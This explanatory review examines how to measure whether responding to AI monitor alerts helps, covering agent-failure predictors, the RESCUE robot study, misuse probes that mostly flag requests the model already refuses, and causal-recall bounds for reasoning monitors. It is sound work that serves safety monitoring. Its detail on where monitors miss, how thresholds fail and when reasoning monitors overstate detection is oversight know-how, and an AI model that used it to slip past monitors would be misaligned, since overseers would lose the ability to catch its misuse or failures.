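In the invented service, the 1% threshold catches 75 harmful conversations and raises 10,000 false alerts each day. Suppose each harmful conversation does as much harm as 1,000 false alerts, and the response prevents a fraction e of that harm. The net daily value of acting on the alerts is then 75,000e − 10,000, where one unit is the harm done by one false alert.

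| Response | Share of harm prevented | Daily value |
|---|---|---|
| Always works | 100% | 65,000 |
| Works half the time | 50% | 27,500 |
| Usually comes too late | 10% | −2,500 |
| Never works | 0% | −10,000 |

The detection rate is 75% in every row, but the monitor has a net benefit only if the response prevents more than 13% of the harm. Delay alone could reduce the share prevented to less than 13%. For example, OpenAI's internal cascade has three automated stages between the probe and a human response, and an agent might complete a harmful action before a person responds.

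### When responding makes an agent worse

A response can also ruin runs that were going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The resulting change in the success rate is

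p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r is the share of those failures that the response rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. The change is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

On questions that require facts from several documents, the responses to alerts cut the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The success rate of an agent running on GLM-4.7 fell by at most 4 percentage points. Nearly all the harm came from responses to alerts in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed.

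The responses did help on simulated household tasks, where an agent running on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. In a 50-task pilot, they fixed about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and broke about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d), for an estimated gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 points. The best statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points. The pilot's estimate of d is very uncertain, because the agent completed only about five of the 50 tasks unaided.

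Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 for the Qwen agent on the document questions, and none raised its success rate above the 57% it reached without intervention. Success ranged from 43% to 54%. With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the results are too imprecise to rank the thresholds, but they give no reason to prefer any of them to not intervening. Intervening at random, at the same rate as the predictor, gave 49% success, close to the predictor's 51% at the original threshold.

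A high risk of failure is a poor guide to whether a response will help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed an agent to the same point several times and compared the outcomes of letting it continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Ordinary logs can't provide this comparison because they record only the outcome of the action taken. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed together along the scale, so no threshold on that score could separate them. Recalibrating the score wouldn't help, because the cases would stay in the same order.

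Training the same kind of predictor on how well handing over turned out, instead of on whether the agent would fail, reduced the average shortfall from the best available action from 0.51 to 0.09. In a test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called, a controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while the ordinary failure-based rule handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, so the method's benefit depends on the task and the available help.

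### RESCUE: robot monitors judged by their results

*RESCUE* applies the same idea to two models that turn camera images and written instructions into the movements of a simulated robot arm. The researchers recorded 1,562 attempts at tasks, of which 262 failed by reaching the 220-step limit. They saved the full state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps. They then ran 128,340 continuations from these states, in which the robot either carried on or first performed a fixed recovery routine, such as pausing and backing away. They used the recorded attempts to calculate how much would be lost by a third response, stopping and starting again.

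The continuations show that many attempts become likely to fail early on. For the model OpenVLA-OFT on a set of harder tasks, only 14 of 66 failed attempts had any saved state from which carrying on met the standard of a 50% chance of success. That rose to 34 when the recovery routine was also an option. In the 14 attempts, the last such state came at a median of step 44. One monitor, which counts how long the arm has barely moved, raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

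#### The cost of a false alarm

The researchers measured all losses and savings in resets, assuming that a typical successful attempt is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. A correct alarm from this monitor saved only about 87 steps, or 0.09 resets, because the robot would have needed a reset after failing anyway. A false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets, counting the reset itself and the replacement attempt, minus the steps saved. One false alarm therefore cancelled out the savings from about 14 correct ones.

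At a failure rate of 14%, acting on the monitor's alarms would do more harm than good if it interrupted more than 1.0% of successful attempts. The researchers had set its threshold to interrupt 5%, and on new attempts it interrupted 7.25%. Acting on the alarms increased the resources used per completed task, measured in resets, by 0.084, or 28%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the break-even false-alarm rate would be only about 3%.

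#### Detection criteria and measured value

The researchers judged 15 combinations of monitor and test set by five common criteria: three versions of AUROC, one measure that combines accuracy with speed, and one check on whether alarms came while recovery was still possible. The combinations passed 61 of these 75 tests. The researchers also tested, at 95% confidence, whether acting on a monitor's alarms led to smaller losses than never intervening, and than acting on random alarms at the same rate. None of the 15 combinations passed the comparison with never intervening, and 5 passed the comparison with random alarms.

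Beating random alarms was weak evidence that a monitor was useful. A monitor whose score the researchers had deliberately reversed beat random alarms on all four of its test sets, although it failed every detection criterion. On all four sets, a decoy that used the true outcomes did better than never intervening, so a good enough monitor could have done so too.

The counts overstate the disagreement between the detection criteria and the value test. Many of the verdicts come from related criteria and overlapping test sets, and a monitor can fail the value test without doing harm. The detection criteria were also too generous. Every failure lasted exactly 220 steps, so counting steps alone gave a perfect AUROC. Controlling for this lowered the AUROC of the monitor described above from 0.979 to 0.637.

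#### Thresholds that never raise an alarm

These figures suggest why five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms when the researchers chose thresholds to minimize loss. If a false alarm does 14 times as much harm as a correct one prevents, stopping helps on average only when the attempt has more than a 93% chance of failing. If no score indicates a chance that high, the best threshold is above all of them. Only one of the eight combinations had a lower estimated loss than never intervening, and chance could explain the difference of 0.006 resets.

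A different response or a weaker robot model made alarms more worthwhile. Using the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra overhead from alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, though the main tests still showed no clear benefit. With the robot model degraded so that it failed 34% of the time, one monitor lowered overhead by 0.043 resets per completed task.

#### How far this applies to language models

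The method also applies to misuse monitors, but the break-even rates don't, because a missed failure in *RESCUE* wastes only time, while a missed case of misuse may be as bad as 1,000 false alerts. The robot results are most relevant to language-model agents whose failures mainly waste effort.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied predictors that use a coding agent's steps so far to predict whether it will fail. Their AUROC was about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models failed the same task reached 0.92. In a separate set of repeated runs, the same model often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another, so retrying could help. But the predictors' alarms mostly identified hard tasks and weak models, where a retry is less likely to succeed.

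Acting on an alert can save computation even when it barely improves the success rate. Shi and Assunção cite a system called Fail-Fast, in which restarting after an alarm raised the success rate by only 0.2 points. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that the same system cut token use by 15% to 20%. The paper also cites activation probes that substantially reduced the amount of generated text by stopping failing runs early.

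### Requests the model would have refused anyway

An alert from a misuse monitor prevents no harmful answer if the model would have refused the request anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Gemma-4-31B received each version eight times, and a version counted as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the 647 indirect versions but only 12 of the blunt ones.

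Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. On the indirect requests, a linear probe caught 67% of those the model refused and 21% of those it answered, a ratio of 3.2. The probe caught 43% overall, but the model had refused about three-quarters of the requests it caught all eight times. An attention probe had the same ratio, and four text monitors had ratios from 1.1 to 6.4.

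The gap narrows as the threshold falls. The last two rows of the table cover 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: refused-to-answered ratio | 13.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Attention probe: refused-to-answered ratio | No answered requests caught | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
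| Linear probe: missed, of 344 | 338 | 319 | 270 | 209 | 160 | 107 |
| Attention probe: missed, of 344 | 337 | 297 | 259 | 208 | 130 | 93 |

A strict threshold mainly catches the obvious requests that the model also refuses. Loosening the threshold from 1% to 10% more than triples the linear probe's catches among the 344, from 74 to 237, while its detection of refused requests can rise by at most half. An operator who looks only at the overall detection rate will therefore underestimate the benefit of a lower threshold. The ratio also depends on which harmless traffic is used to set the threshold. When Karne reset the thresholds to 1% on a second collection of conversations, the linear probe's ratio rose to 8.1 and the attention probe's to 11.3.

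The combined ratio for the text monitors was above 1 in all eight categories of harm, and two graders both found harmful answers to 297 of the 344 requests. These results are evidence against the possibility that the model answers the milder requests and the monitors rightly concentrate on the severe ones. The study is limited to single requests in English, and language models wrote the new versions.

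Operators should therefore measure detection on requests that the model would answer, ideally weighting each request by how often the model answers it. If the model answers request A in two of eight attempts and request B in all eight, catching A prevents about a quarter as much harm as catching B, other things being equal. Catching a refused request is still useful if the operator acts on the whole account, since someone who meets a refusal may reword the request and succeed.

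### Bounds on causal recall

A similar problem arises in tests of monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint at an answer, and check whether the monitor detects its influence. But the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines causal recall as the detection rate among outcomes that would not have occurred without the added material.

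Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 25 of 100 runs without the hint and in 85 of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 85, and up to 25 might have happened anyway. Nobody can tell which runs the hint changed, because each run happens either with the hint or without it. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 51 of the 85 runs, all 51 might be among the 60 that the hint caused, which gives a causal recall of 51 of 60, or 85%. But 25 of the detections might instead be among the other 25 runs, in which case the monitor detected only 26 of the 60, and causal recall is 43%.

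In general, let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the behaviour with and without the hint, T the monitor's detection rate when the behaviour occurs with the hint, and R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. If p₁ is greater than p₀, then

max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, T/R)

The bounds hold even if the hint prevents the behaviour in some runs. Both equal T when the behaviour never occurs without the hint, so researchers can get a precise answer by choosing behaviours that are rare without it.

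The upper bound equals a measure that OpenAI researchers introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. It can be misleading when used alone. After Fu and colleagues trained one model to explain its reasoning more openly, a score based on the upper bound rose by 12 points on one task, while the matching score based on the lower bound fell by 6 points. The OpenAI evaluations can also use activations, so the same bounds could apply to probes. But causal recall concerns what led to the behaviour, so a monitor could score perfectly on it even if the response to its alerts had no effect.

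### Withholding the response at random

A company could measure the value of its alerts by withholding the response from a random share of them and comparing the outcomes. Comparing runs that raised alerts with runs that did not would be misleading, because the runs that raised alerts probably had more problems to begin with.

Suppose an alert restarts a coding agent, and the company withholds the restart for a random half of 1,000 alerts. If 50% of the restarted tasks succeed and 40% of those not restarted do, the restart raises the success rate by an estimated 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 16. If 8% of all tasks raise an alert, restarting after every alert raises the overall success rate by 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 points. The company can weigh that gain against the cost of the restarts. Withholding the restart for only a tenth of alerts would leave fewer tasks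 without one, but would require about 2.8 times as many alerts for the same precision.

Cases that score nearest the threshold are the most useful for setting it. If responding to cases just above the threshold does more harm than good, the threshold is too low. To find out whether it is too high, the company can respond to a random sample of cases just below it. When a response may change what a user does next, the company should randomise whole accounts instead of single messages. Whoever judges the outcomes should not know which cases received a response.

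Vasudev and colleagues recommend making this comparison on a small scale before deployment, by running 50 to 100 tasks with the response on and off. No one appears to have published such an experiment on a live activation monitor.

Withholding the response to an alert is much harder to justify when the misuse is serious. If the invented service withheld a fully effective response from 5% of its alerts, it would spare about 500 harmless users a day but let through about 112 harmful conversations a month. The people harmed might never have used the service or agreed to an experiment. When a request concerns weapons, the company already has good reason to think that blocking the answer helps, and one failure could do more harm than the experiment's results could justify.

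Randomly withholding the response to some alerts is defensible only when the company is unsure whether the response helps and any harm would be small and reversible. A failing coding task could meet that standard. Even then, the company should decide in advance when it will stop the trial if the group without the response does worse.

For dangerous requests, the company can block the real reply and let a copy of the conversation continue in a closed test environment. A judge then grades the copy's answer, which the user never sees. This shows how often blocking the reply prevented a harmful answer, but not what the user would have done with it. The company can also randomly assign each flagged request one of two protective responses, such as a full refusal or a limited safe answer, so every flagged request is still protected.
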